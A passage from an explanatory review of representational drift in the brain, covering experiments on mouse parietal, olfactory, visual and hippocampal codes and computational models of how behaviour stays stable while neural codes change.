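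Running along a track for a reward is also a weak test of memory. An animal could do it without knowing exactly where it was, and no score shows that its knowledge of the track stayed constant. Driscoll and colleagues similarly criticised some earlier work for measuring changes without a learned behaviour or in tasks that did not need the recorded region.

### A T-maze that the mice had mastered

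Driscoll and colleagues therefore chose a task with right and wrong answers. Mice ran on a ball through a virtual T-shaped maze 4.5 metres long. The colour of the walls at the start, white or black, signalled whether to turn left or right at the end. The second half of the corridor looked the same on every trial, so the mouse had to remember which way to turn. Training took four to eight weeks. The researchers then imaged neurons in five mice for three to eight weeks, following 100 to 300 a day in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links the senses to movement. They required each mouse to stay above 70% correct for more than twenty consecutive days, and most did much better.

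The mice needed this part of the brain to do the task. In a separate group of mice, the researchers silenced it by using light to activate inhibitory neurons. Performance dropped from about 85% correct to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had mastered the maze. The silencing may have spread to neighbouring areas, but the result makes it unlikely that the drifting cells had become irrelevant to the task.

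On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about whether the trial was a left or right one. Only about 2% of these did so on every day the researchers could identify them. A cell that lost its preference usually became uninformative, and fewer than 5% of cells came to prefer the opposite turn. Across the population, though, the proportion of informative cells, the correlations between cells and the accuracy of a decoder fitted to each day's data all stayed roughly constant from day to day, and differences between individual mice persisted.

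A decoder fitted on one day became steadily less accurate on later days but remained above chance, and it was more accurate when it used more cells. Driscoll and colleagues say that the population retained stable information for over a week. The evidence for longer periods is weaker because only two of the five mice contributed to the twenty-day comparison. The researchers conclude that a fixed readout could support better-than-chance choices between two options, but that near-perfect performance would probably require a readout that changes along with the code.

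Driscoll and colleagues tested whether the cells' roles appeared to change because the mice ran differently. They fitted a statistical model of each cell's activity, using the mouse's running, its position in the maze, the type of trial, the rewards and the pauses between trials. They then used the model from one day to predict the same cell's activity on other days. The model should still have worked if only the behaviour had changed. It worked well on neighbouring days, but after several weeks it did no better, on average, than an empty model. After about twenty days, a cell that had a clear relation to behaviour was more likely to have lost or switched it than to have kept it, and only about 7% of cells kept it throughout. Population activity was somewhat more alike on trials with similar behaviour, but this effect was small compared with the change over time. The mice performed almost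 perfectly on the first few trials of each day, so they were not forgetting the maze overnight and learning it again.

Two of these mice then learned two more wall patterns, one after the other, while continuing with the original pair. This kind of sequential learning causes catastrophic forgetting in artificial networks, but the mice maintained their performance on the old patterns. The new patterns made cells' relations to behaviour change faster within a session, though the old code drifted at about the usual rate from one day to the next. The new patterns also tended to recruit neurons that had responded to the old ones during the previous ten days, so the old associations were not preserved by being kept in a separate set of cells. With only two animals, this is better evidence that such learning is possible than of how much it disturbs a code.

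### Smells that lose their old code

Activity in the olfactory, or piriform, cortex drifts further. This area receives signals from the olfactory bulb, and researchers had believed that the combination of active neurons in the cortex encodes the odour's identity. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded electrical spikes instead of calcium, using a 32-site silicon probe cemented to the skull so it could not move. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. The shape of a neuron's spikes on the last day had a median correlation of 0.97 with their shape on the first, compared with 0.31 for different neurons on the same day, which is good evidence that they were following the same cells.

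Every eight days, the mice smelled four or eight neutral odours, seven times each. Fewer than 3% of the neurons responded to the set of odours in the same way throughout. Schoonover and colleagues measured the size of each neuron's response to each odour and compared measurements taken at different times. The earlier measurement explained 94% of the variance in the later one within a day, 52% after eight days and 8% after 32. They also fitted a classifier to the activity in the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, which some researchers regard as the part of the response that identifies an odour. Its accuracy was 74% on the first day and 33% on the last, compared with 25% for chance.

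The speed of this drift can be measured by how fast the angle between the old and new activity vectors grows. At 90 degrees, their cosine similarity is zero. Even within a day the angle is well above zero, because responses vary from one sniff to the next. Schoonover and colleagues found that it grew by roughly one degree a day and approached 89.4 degrees with a time constant of 28.3 days. After 32 days, it had therefore increased about two thirds of the way from its normal within-day value to complete dissimilarity. The proportion of neurons that responded to an odour hardly changed over this period, so the cortex had not become less responsive overall. The relations between the responses to different odours also changed.

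The mice had no task to perform with most of these odours, so the recordings show that the representation changed but not that the mice's perception stayed the same. Schoonover and colleagues addressed this for one odour by pairing it with foot shocks. The mice kept retreating from that odour, and not from others, for the rest of the experiment, but its code still drifted by 1.2 degrees a day, compared with 1.0 for neutral odours. The 95% confidence interval for the shock odour, based on five mice, runs from 0.7 to 1.8 degrees, which allows a modest stabilising effect but rules out a code that stayed fixed for as long as the fear lasted.

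This is also the closest these recordings come to a behavioural disposition. The mice still tended to flee in response to an odour, although the cortical pattern it evoked had changed. The tendency was narrow, and the researchers tested it with only a few odours.

### Elapsed time and repeated experience

An animal that runs the same track every day gains a day of age and a day of practice together, so its recordings cannot show which of them moves the code. Suppose the change in a code is

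a × (days elapsed) + b × (visits made).

If the animal visits once a day, the two numbers are equal and only the sum a + b can be measured. Separating a from b requires different schedules, such as one place the animal visits every day and another it visits once a week.

In the hippocampus, drift seems to increase with the number of visits. van der Veldt and colleagues report that Khatib and colleagues accelerated drift by regularly returning animals to the same environment, which corresponds to a positive b. Time matters too, since codes change between visits that are far apart. Geva and colleagues (2023), cited by Yuan, Serences and Aoi in a paper discussed below, report that time and experience affect distinct aspects of hippocampal drift. If so, the sum above is too simple, and each aspect of the code would need its own a and b.

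In olfactory cortex, by contrast, Schoonover and colleagues found that the code for odours presented every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, while the code for unfamiliar odours, presented every eight days, drifted by 0.9 degrees a day. In another experiment, they presented odours daily for sixteen days and then only every eight days. After the switch, the codes for familiar and unfamiliar odours both drifted by 1.0 degree a day, so daily exposure slowed the drift only while it continued.

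van der Veldt and colleagues treat acceleration by experience as the general pattern, but the odour result is hard to fit into it. The tasks differ in ways that could matter, since a mouse exploring a place may keep learning about it and the mice in the odour experiments had nothing to do but sniff. No single experiment here compares both regions on the same schedule.

The kind of experience that matters most for a sequential learner is learning something else. van der Veldt and colleagues cite Elyasaf and colleagues, who found that exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift of the code for an old one. In parietal cortex, learning the new wall patterns did not measurably change the daily rate of drift. Neither result suggests that drift is simply damage from new learning, since we would expect such damage to make drift faster.

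### Codes that hardly move

*Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over six months in the olfactory bulb, one synapse before the olfactory cortex. This held for both single neurons and the population of mitral cells, which carry the bulb's output, and in both awake and anaesthetised mice. A change in sniffing should affect the bulb as well as the cortex, so the bulb's stability suggests that much of the cortical drift arises after the bulb, in the cortex itself or in the connections leading to it. The comparison is indirect, however, because the bulb and cortex recordings came from different mice and used different methods.

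Measured drift in visual cortex depends strongly on the stimulus. Marks and Goard (2021), as cited in *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024), found that population responses in mice to drifting gratings, which are moving patterns of stripes, stayed stable for weeks, while the encoding of natural movies in the same region changed considerably. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, see a wider pattern in visual cortex, in which drift appears most often with movies and photographs, while a neuron's preference for stripes of a certain angle or spacing can last a long time. The probe-set problem therefore also arises in living brains, since someone who recorded responses only to gratings would have concluded that visual cortex does not drift.

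Some of the most stable neural codes occur during very repetitive behaviour. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite the exceptionally stable spatial tuning of bats that fly fixed routes, although spatial tuning changes a lot in mice. They also cite face-responsive neurons in monkeys, which can keep their preferences for months.

Songbirds are a closer test because the song of an adult zebra finch is the behaviour one would most expect to need a fixed neural code. The bird sings one song with little variation, and precisely timed firing in a region called HVC drives it. Recordings from HVC have given conflicting results. Driscoll and colleagues cite Liberti and colleagues (2016), who found a mixture of stable and changing features there. Van der Veldt and colleagues reconcile the findings by noting that drift is minimal when the bird performs its stereotyped song, and greater when it sings by itself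 as if practising, or after sleep. They also expect most plasticity and learning to occur during practice and sleep, so part of the drift may accompany small adjustments to the song.

Studies also disagree about whether activity in mammalian motor areas is stable. Driscoll and colleagues describe many studies that found stable activity in motor cortex and some that found subtle shifts over days. Mau and colleagues list reports of unchanged movements despite drift in motor areas, along with a report to the contrary. Van der Veldt and colleagues compare regions and find the least drift in those close to the senses and to movement, strong drift in association areas such as parietal cortex, and the most drift in the hippocampus. The lateral septum is downstream of the hippocampus but drifts less, so the order does not follow the number of steps from the senses.

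Olfactory cortex is an exception, a primary sensory area whose code is almost unrecognisable after a month. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that its wiring may explain this. Fibres from the olfactory bulb enter this cortex without apparent order, whereas visual cortex preserves a map of the retina, so olfactory cortex may have less to keep a neuron in a particular role. The comparison between regions is rough, because the studies used different tasks, measures and lengths of time, and the results with gratings and movies show how much can depend on the stimulus alone.

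### Whether the behaviour was really constant

The neural codes of bats on fixed routes and birds in full performance may be stable for either of two reasons. Repetitive behaviour may need a stable code, or it may involve few of the unnoticed changes in behaviour that look like drift in other studies. The second explanation has become the main objection to the drift literature.

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, tested whether changes in behaviour could explain some apparent drift. They used recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection that an earlier study had used to document drift in mouse visual cortex. The mice saw the same 30-second film many times in two blocks, more than an hour apart. Neurons in the primary visual cortex responded more similarly within a block than between blocks, as one would expect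 from drift. But many mice's pupil size and running speed had also changed between the blocks, which indicates a change in arousal. The code stayed rather stable in mice that behaved much the same in both blocks, and the mice with the largest changes in pupil size showed the most apparent drift.

Sadeh and Clopath then compared two ways in which arousal might act. It could multiply a neuron's response to the film, or it could add a contribution of its own:

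response = stimulus part + behaviour part + noise.

If arousal multiplied the response, the neurons that responded most reliably to the film should also have been the most affected by pupil size. The recordings showed no such relation, which favours the view that arousal adds to the response. A neuron might fire 10 spikes in response to a scene, and 5 more whenever the mouse is alert. If the mouse is drowsy in the first block and alert in the second, the response rises from 10 spikes to 15. An experimenter who takes only the film into account will record a change in the film's representation, even though no synapse has changed and the neuron responds to the film and to arousal as it did before.

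The effect is convincing, but the two blocks were only about an hour apart. The link to pupil size was also weaker in one of the two data sets, where longer blocks gave the mice more time to change within a block. Schoonover and colleagues had already argued against arousal as the explanation for changes over longer periods. Arousal goes up and down, so it should make responses scatter around a fixed average, but the odour codes moved further from their starting point every week.

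That answer assumes that behaviour itself has no trend. Yuan and colleagues tested this assumption by tracking the eyes of fourteen adults with a camera as they looked freely at photographs for five seconds at a time, in six sessions over about three weeks. For each photograph, the researchers mapped where a person's gaze had rested and measured how much of one session's map would have to move, and how far, to match another's. Maps from distant sessions differed more than maps from neighbouring ones, so the way people looked at the same image was drifting. Their gaze also became more concentrated as the pictures grew familiar.

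To test how changes in gaze could affect a representation, Yuan and colleagues dimmed the less-viewed parts of each photograph and passed the results through CORnet-S, an artificial network built to resemble the visual areas of a primate brain. The network's weights stayed fixed, but activity in all four of its modules became less similar as the sessions grew further apart. The trend disappeared when the researchers shuffled the gaze data across sessions. The network's code appeared to drift because its input changed between sessions, even though the image on the screen was the same.

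The time between sessions explained only 0.12% of the variance in the gaze maps, and there were no recordings from the participants' brains. The simulation shows that changes in gaze can produce a trend in a representation, but not how much of the drift in any real recording comes from them. Yuan and colleagues present this effect as adding to drift from inside the brain, not replacing it.

The objection is strongest for films and photographs, which give the animal much to look at, and for which earlier studies often recorded eye movements coarsely or not at all. It would also explain why gratings, which offer little to explore, evoke steadier responses. It is weaker for the T-maze, where the model for each cell took account of running and position, although Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the cells might have had a stable relation to something unmeasured. In the odour recordings,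 responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different speeds in the same neurons during the same sessions, so a general change in arousal cannot account for the difference. For the objection to hold there, the mice would have had to change their sniffing in a way that depended on the odour.

These experiments treated behaviour as constant if performance on the scored task stayed constant. In the T-maze, the score was based on one left or right choice per trial, and a mouse can make the same choice with a different posture, gaze or even strategy. Constant performance can therefore hide changes in behaviour. It can also hide a loss of knowledge, and none of the experiments tested whether a mouse that still turned correctly had kept everything else it once knew about the maze.

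### Synapses that come and go

The recordings measure activity but mostly not the synaptic weights behind it. The closest long-term evidence about the weights comes from dendritic spines, tiny protrusions on a neuron's branches where most excitatory synapses sit. Researchers can photograph the same stretch of branch through a microscope on different days and see which spines have appeared, disappeared or remained.

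Spines in the hippocampus turn over completely within weeks, according to the studies that Mau and colleagues review. Persistent spines are more common in the neocortex, where a substantial proportion may last for the animal's whole life. Large spines are more likely to survive than small ones. If some spines are permanent, the fraction that survives in repeated images should level off above zero. In an invented example, 20% of spines are permanent and the rest have an average life of ten days, with the same chance of disappearing every day. After thirty days 24% of the original spines would remain, and after sixty days just over 20%. If no spines were permanent, the figures would be 5% and 0.2%. In an experiment that lasted only a few weeks, very slow turnover could still look like permanence.

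The pattern resembles the one for activity, with more change in the hippocampus than in the neocortex. Driscoll and colleagues mention that spines turn over faster in the hippocampus than in the part of the cortex that handles touch, which they think fits the idea that association areas are more changeable than sensory ones. Mau and colleagues find it plausible that the loss of synapses causes the drift, partly because synapses in cultured cells continue to form and disappear when a drug or other treatment blocks all firing, so the turnover does not depend on activity. But they say no one has shown directly that it is a major source of drift.

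In the olfactory bulb, the odour responses of output cells remain relatively stable for months, even though new neurons join the circuits throughout adult life and earlier imaging found extensive structural change there. Turnover in the wiring evidently need not change the neural code. Nor does the survival of a spine show that its synapse is stable, because the synapse can grow stronger or weaker while the spine stays in place. Counting surviving spines therefore gives a rough measure of which connections exist, but misses the changes in strength that matter for parametric stability.

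A direct test would follow the spines and firing of the same neurons over weeks, which Mau and colleagues describe as technically challenging. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* provides part of such a test. The researchers filmed about 1,000 hippocampal neurons at a time while mice ran through a virtual corridor, and labelled a handful of them red so they could find them again afterwards. They found that the place cells had larger excitatory synapses than the silent cells, which connects a neuron's role to the size of its synapses. Synapse size is much closer to a weight than a spine count is. Learning whether the synapses change when a neuron loses its place field would require measuring them before and after the loss.

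## How behaviour can stay the same while the neural code changes

The mice in the T-maze kept turning the right way for weeks, even though which cells signalled the turn changed. Three main explanations could account for this. The activity may change only in the null space of a fixed readout, where changes don't affect the output. Individual cells may change while the geometry of the population's responses, or the way its activity unfolds over time, stays the same. Or the readout may keep adjusting as the code changes.

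An example with two neurons shows how these explanations differ. Suppose a left turn produces the activity (3, 1) and a right turn (1, 1), measured relative to each neuron's average, and the readout adds the two numbers. The outputs are 4 and 2. If the activity drifts in the readout's null space, to (1, 3) for left and (2, 0) for right, the outputs are still 4 and 2, although the two patterns are now further apart. If the whole code rotates instead, its geometry stays the same, but the old readout fails, as it did in the small linear network.

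Preserved geometry can therefore explain stable behaviour only if the readout rotates with the code or the code moves in a direction that doesn't affect the readout.

### How long a fixed readout lasts

A single readout of 100 neurons has a null space of 99 dimensions. On average, only 1% of the squared length of a random drift step lies along the readout, so random drift does little damage at first. But the steps add up, and a random walk eventually ruins any fixed readout. The test is therefore whether the observed drift does less damage than random drift would.

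Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, ran this test on the T-maze recordings of Driscoll and colleagues. They used linear decoders to estimate the mouse's position, speed and heading, which is harder than telling left from right. When a decoder was fitted and tested on the same day, its average position error was 47 centimetres in the 4.5-metre maze, compared with about 1.5 metres for chance. About ten well-chosen cells were enough for good estimates on any one day, but the best cells kept changing, and at most 1% of cells ranked in the top tenth on every day.

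A decoder fitted on one day became worse on other days. The researchers therefore looked for a single set of weights M that would work on all of them, by minimising

Σ ‖x_d − Mᵀz_d‖²,

where z_d is the neural activity on day d, x_d is the variable to estimate, and the sum runs over the days. They did this for four mice, with 101 to 146 cells each and recordings that spanned 7 to 15 days. The shared decoder was slightly but significantly worse than decoders fitted to each day separately. It was much better than a shared decoder for simulated data in which the code drifted at random at a matched rate. For three of the four mice, the simulation came close to the real result if drift stayed within 14 to 26 dimensions, around 20% of the total.

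So a readout can tolerate a week or two of drift with a small loss of accuracy. But the researchers found this readout by fitting it to activity from all the days at once, which a brain can't do because the later activity hasn't happened yet.

Rule and colleagues also measured the direction of the drift, on a scale where 0 is the average for random directions and 1 is perfect alignment. Its alignment was 0.36 with the directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial, and 0.15 with those that encoded the mouse's position. Random drift would rarely have exceeded 0.06 to 0.10, so the observed drift affected the position code more than random drift would have. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that drift stays in the null space. The researchers conclude that it would eventually destroy any fixed readout, and they expect the code to change completely over months.

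Fixed readouts seem to do better in the primary visual cortex. Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, analysed two public data sets from the Allen Institute, one of which had three sessions for each of 73 mice. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish the responses to different stimuli lost little or no accuracy over days. The code had still changed, since another classifier could identify, with 68% accuracy, which of two sessions a response to the same second of film came from. But the drift was mostly along directions in which responses to the same stimulus already varied a lot. A classifier that stays accurate despite this variation within a session depends little on those directions, which may be why it also stays accurate despite the drift. The angle between average responses grew by less than a degree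 a day, so these recordings test fixed readouts less severely than the T-maze recordings do.

### A readout that keeps adjusting

If a fixed readout slowly fails, the next thing to know is how much it would have to change to keep up. Rule and colleagues gave each day its own weights M_d and penalised changes from one session to the next:

(1 − λ) Σ ‖x_d − M_dᵀz_d‖² + λ Σ ‖M_{d+1} − M_d‖².

When λ is zero, each day has its own best decoder, and as λ approaches 1, all the days have to share one. At intermediate values of λ, changing the weights by about 12–25% per session was enough to match the accuracy of the separate decoders.

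This calculation again uses all the days at once, so Rule and colleagues also tested whether a neuron could keep up as the days went by. They used the least mean squares rule, which changes each weight in proportion to its input's activity and the current error. Weight changes of about 10% a day kept the decoder about as accurate as the single decoder fitted to all the days. Matching that accuracy on the randomly drifting data would have required changes of 93% a day, and at 10% a day the decoder did worse than chance. The required change shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and a neuron in the cortex receives at least ten times as many inputs as these decoders had. When the researchers combined the cells of several mice into a population of 1,238, the required change levelled off below 4% a day.

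Such changes are plausible for synapses, but the learning rule also requires an error signal. In these simulations, that signal came from the mouse's true position. Rule and colleagues suggest that a real circuit might get this signal by detecting mismatches with the outside world, or between its activity and another circuit's predictions.

*Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022) proposes a mechanism that needs no external error signal. It combines Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, with homeostasis, which keeps each neuron's overall activity within its usual range. For example, a readout neuron might fire at one spot in the maze because ten other neurons fire there. If one of the ten stops responding at that spot, the other nine still make the readout neuron fire. Any other neuron that starts firing there gains a stronger connection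 to the readout neuron, which soon has ten reliable inputs again. After enough replacements, none of the original ten may remain, but the readout neuron still fires at the same spot. Feedback among the readout neurons can correct some of the remaining errors. The mechanism relies on redundancy and gradual drift. If most of the ten changed at once, too little of the old code would remain to guide the repair.

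A readout can also keep track of the few patterns that dominate the population's activity. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, simulated a network whose readout continually estimates these patterns and adjusts only the weights that apply to them. This readout learned faster and with smaller weight changes than methods that adjust each neuron's weights separately. The method still needs an explicit error signal, and it assumes that the dominant patterns change slowly compared with how fast the readout updates its estimate of them. Godin and Thivierge present it as an abstract account of what synapses might achieve, because parts of the rule need information that a single synapse wouldn't have.

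All the T-maze data come from mice that ran the maze regularly, so their readouts had frequent opportunities to adjust. Such adjustment can explain how practised behaviour survives drift, but it does not fully explain how an animal retains a skill or fact it has not used for months. If the code drifts during that time, the readout will go out of date unless something reactivates the two together, perhaps during sleep.

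### Preserved geometry and dynamics

Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022), in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, tested whether relations among different places survive drift. Five mice explored enclosures of six shapes over 32 days. Two shapes were familiar, and the other four were intermediate between them. The researchers followed 4,070 cells and compared maps of where each cell fired across every pair of sessions. Maps from sessions close together in time were similar, but the similarity fell towards zero as the time between sessions increased.

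Keinath and colleagues then plotted each mouse's sessions as points on a plane, with similar sessions close together. One direction on the plane corresponded to the passage of time and another to the shape of the enclosure. The angle between them ranged from 85 to 100 degrees across the five mice, so the two were nearly independent. The codes for the two familiar enclosures also drifted in similar directions, 4 to 24 degrees apart. In simulations, only drift that affected all the enclosures together produced this pattern.

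Such drift can be harmless. Suppose the neural code represents two enclosures as the points (0, 0) and (0, 2), and drift moves them to (5, 0) and (5, 2). A fixed readout of the vertical coordinate still identifies each enclosure, because the drift lies in the readout's null space. The geometry also persists, because both points shift by the same amount.

The researchers confirmed that the information remained usable by matching each session to the most similar one in a six-day series. The match still identified the enclosure well when the two sessions were more than 19 days apart.

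The result applies only to the distinction between enclosures. A fixed readout of the mouse's position would probably be much less accurate, since maps of the same enclosure made weeks apart had so little in common. The geometry also changed somewhat, as the maps of the two familiar enclosures became less alike over the experiment. The mice were only exploring, so the experiment didn't measure whether they still recognised each enclosure. Schoonover and colleagues found that the relations between responses to different odours also changed in the olfactory cortex, so brains don't preserve such geometry everywhere.

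Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, made a similar argument about movement. They recorded from the motor, premotor and somatosensory cortex of monkeys that performed the same reaching task for up to two years. They reduced each day's activity to a few dominant patterns, traced how these rose and fell during a reach, and found the linear transformation that best aligned one day's traces with another's. After alignment, the traces remained similar and a decoder could predict the movement from them over the whole period, whereas decoders fitted directly to the recorded neurons became much less accurate.

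Part of that deterioration was inevitable, because implanted electrodes lose some neurons and pick up others. The experiment therefore shows that different samples of neurons, taken years apart, reflect the same underlying dynamics, but it does not show how much any one neuron changed. The alignment also fits a new transformation for each pair of days, which amounts to letting the readout change. A brain would have to make this adjustment in some other way. Stable dynamics would make it much easier, because one transformation of the whole code could replace thousands of unrelated corrections.

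### A code that wanders among equally good solutions

None of this explains why the code moves in the first place. One answer is that learning never quite stops, and many sets of weights do the job equally well. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, worked out how ordinary learning can carry a network from one good solution to another. The simplest of his models has a single layer with output y = Wx and learns by Oja's rule, a form of Hebbian learning:

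ΔW = η y (x − Wᵀy)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. The rule strengthens connections between active inputs and active outputs, and the subtracted term stops the weights from growing without limit. The network learns to preserve the directions in which its inputs vary most, and to suppress the rest. Pashakhanloo calls the suppressed part task-irrelevant.

A simple example is a network with three inputs and two outputs, where x₁ and x₂ vary a lot and x₃ varies little. A perfect solution copies the first two inputs and ignores the third, so W has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Any rotation of the two outputs is just as good, because it preserves the same information. The expression in brackets, x − Wᵀy, is the part of the input that the network fails to reconstruct, which at this solution is (0, 0, x₃). The weights don't change if x₃ is zero, because there is nothing to correct, or if x₁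 and x₂ are both zero, because the outputs are then zero. So only an input with both a relevant part (x₁ or x₂) and an irrelevant part (x₃) can disturb the solution.

Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the next input (1, 0, 1). The rule changes the first row of W to (1, 0, 0.1), so the first output now responds slightly to the irrelevant input. If the input after that is (0, 1, 1), the second row becomes (−0.01, 1, 0.099), and the first row hardly changes. The first input alone now evokes (0.999, −0.01) instead of (1, 0). Further learning moves the weights back towards a perfect solution, which may differ from the original one. About half of the shift remains, as a rotation of the whole code by roughly 0.3 degrees.

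With different inputs, the rotation could just as easily have gone the other way. The network therefore makes a random walk among the solutions, and nothing pulls it back, because all of them are equally good. The same reasoning gives the speed. The typical squared tilt towards the irrelevant inputs is proportional to ηλ, where λ is the variance of each of those inputs. The rotation in one step is proportional to η, the tilt and the irrelevant input, so its square is proportional to η² × ηλ × λ. With n inputs, m outputs, a small λ and a variance of 1 for the relevant inputs, Pashakhanloo's formula for the total rate of drift is

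D ≈ η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m)/8.

Doubling the learning rate makes drift eight times as fast. Doubling the variance of the irrelevant inputs, or quadrupling their number, makes it four times as fast.

Pashakhanloo found the same dependence on irrelevant inputs in a second Hebbian network and in two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. In the two-layer networks, learning adjusts both the hidden code and the output weights, so they rotate together. Performance stays constant both because the geometry persists and because the readout keeps adjusting, so two of the three explanations apply. In a nonlinear version, hidden units responded to particular positions on a ring, much like place cells. With further training, their preferred positions changed, but the similarities between the codes for different positions stayed the same.

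The brain's synapses also fluctuate without any learning. When Pashakhanloo added random noise to the weights, the noise moved the code equally in all directions and, once strong enough, became the main cause of drift. Drift caused by learning depends on the statistics of the inputs and favours some directions over others. With handwritten digits as input, drift from learning was fastest for representations of intermediate size and vanished when the network had enough outputs that it didn't have to suppress any of the input, whereas drift from strong synaptic noise kept increasing with the size of the representation.

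Recordings from the mouse auditory cortex suggest that random synaptic change and Hebbian plasticity both contribute to drift. *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning* (2026) concludes that neither alone can account for the observed activity. A Simons Foundation (2023) article on a model of this kind describes a direct test, checking whether neurons with faster synaptic turnover also drift faster.

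### Sparser codes, dropout and new memories

Braun and colleagues showed that, in linear networks, some sets of weights tolerate noise much better than others that perform equally well. According to *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, networks that keep learning with noise drift slowly towards these more robust solutions, where the loss is flat and fewer units are active. This happens in three overlapping phases. The network first learns the environment, then its code becomes sparser over a period orders of magnitude longer, and finally the code wanders without further improvement. Data from four laboratories fit this account. As mice spent more time in the same environment, activity in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, became sparser and more informative about position. Part of the drift in long recordings may therefore have a direction, even if performance stopped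 improving long ago.

*Stability through plasticity* makes the related argument that synapses don't have to become rigid to protect a memory. In its model, drift moves a memory from the state that learning first found to sparser states that later changes are less likely to disturb. Careful coordination of many synapses can completely prevent new learning from interfering with old memories, but only in a network with one hidden layer that stores fewer memories than it has input neurons.

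Aitken and colleagues tried to identify the noise that causes drift from the drift's geometry. They added several types of noise to image-recognition networks that kept learning, and compared the resulting drift with the recordings from mouse visual cortex. Drift in the mice mostly followed the directions in which activity was already large and variable, and the most active neurons tended to become less active later. Of the noise types tested, only dropout of whole units reproduced these features well. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network cannot depend on any few of them. The match makes dropout-like noise in the brain a reasonable hypothesis, though another process could produce drift with the same geometry.

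Drift could also come from storing new memories. In networks with realistic synapses, each new memory partly overwrites the old ones, so the network's response to the same input gradually becomes less like the original. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025) argues that this makes drift inevitable in any brain that keeps learning, and tests the idea by fitting a network model to long-term recordings from the mouse hippocampus. In this account each change degrades the old memory, whereas in Pashakhanloo's model the new code is as good as the old one. It would be hard to distinguish the two accounts by measuring only performance on an easy task.

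### Drift with fixed synapses

In all these models, the code drifts because weights change. Haimerl and Machens (2025) show in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* that the code can also drift while every synapse stays the same. They simulated networks of neurons that inhibit one another and together track an input, and varied only how easily each neuron fires (its excitability).

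In a network of six neurons, lowering one neuron's excitability makes it fire less. It then inhibits its neighbours less, so they respond more to the inputs it used to cover, and their preferred inputs shift towards its own. If it stops firing altogether, its neighbours respond to those inputs in its place. An experimenter would see one cell stop firing and others change their tuning, but the fixed readout still follows the input, with slightly larger errors in the direction the silent neuron used to cover.

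The same happened in a network of 2,592 neurons with 169 inputs. Small daily changes in excitability made cells join and leave the code at rates like those recorded in mice, but the error of the fixed readout stayed constant. In this model, the drift is confined to the null space because the network's inhibition compensates for each change.

The synapses in this model stay fixed, but the representation still drifts, so fixed synapses alone would not give a brain a stable code.

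In the same model, a decoder fitted to one day of simulated activity did badly on other days, although the network's own readout worked throughout. The decoder's weights reflected how the neurons happened to respond that day, so they differed from the readout's weights. A decoder's failure in a real experiment is therefore weak evidence that a fixed readout in the brain would fail.

Haimerl and Machens found that a decoder fitted to many days was close to optimal in their simulation. In Rule and colleagues' analysis of mouse data, the corresponding decoder was significantly worse than decoders fitted to single days, which suggests that some real drift affects the readout. But that comparison used at most 146 cells per mouse, and a readout with access to thousands might have lost less accuracy.

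Tuning curves may help to decide between the explanations. If a neuron's excitability changes while its synapses stay fixed, its preference can shift only a limited distance from the one those synapses give it, but if the synapses change at random, the preference can eventually end up anywhere. Haimerl and Machens report that the limited shifts in recordings from motor cortex fit their model, although a larger share of neurons hardly changed in the simulation than in the recordings. Short recordings could show limited shifts under the synaptic explanation as well, so this test also needs long recordings.

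### Whether learning something else speeds up drift

In Pashakhanloo's model, input that the network learns to ignore makes the code for everything else drift faster. If new memories overwrite old ones, new learning should also speed up drift. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024) tested this in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* by putting mice in a new environment for an hour after each visit to a familiar track. The place cells' code for the track drifted more slowly than it did without the new environments, although the researchers had expected it to drift faster.

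The experiment doesn't refute Pashakhanloo's model, because in the model irrelevant inputs arrive together with relevant ones. He notes that he did not consider irrelevant stimuli in a separate context. In the small network above, an input without any relevant part changes nothing at a perfect solution, so a separate irrelevant experience would have little effect. This could explain why drift didn't increase, but not why it slowed down.

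Elyasaf and colleagues suggest that different memories occupy different regions of the space of possible activity patterns, and that each memory's region limits how far the others can drift. *Hebbian learning accounts for the effects of experience and novel exposure* offers a different explanation, which keeps the idea of overwriting. It assumes that the track and the new environment activate largely separate inputs to CA1, and that the total amount of learning in a given period is fixed. Suppose the hippocampus makes 100 units of synaptic change a day, and without a new environment all of them affect inputs that the track uses. If the new environment takes up 60 units and its inputs are separate, only 40 are left to disturb the code for the track.

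Without the assumption of a fixed total, learning about the new environment would add changes elsewhere and leave the old drift as it was. An experiment could test the other assumption by making the new environment resemble the track. If the two then shared many inputs, the protection should weaken or disappear. Pashakhanloo suggests testing his prediction with mice that have to detect one odour among distracting ones, since researchers can control the number of distractors. Until someone compares both arrangements in the same animals, the safest reading is that the effect on drift depends on how much the new experience shares with the old, as well as on how much new learning takes place.

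### Purpose or by-product

Zaki and Cai list three proposals about drift: it is a flaw that the brain has to compensate for, it enables continual learning, or it marks experiences with when they happened. The argument that drift is a flaw, or at least a by-product, is that models can produce it without assuming it has a function. Noise and continued learning are enough, and so is storing new memories in a limited number of synapses. Drift also has drawbacks. A readout has to change constantly to keep up with it, and Haimerl and Machens point out that if drift comes from synaptic change, small errors at one stage of processing could grow at later stages.

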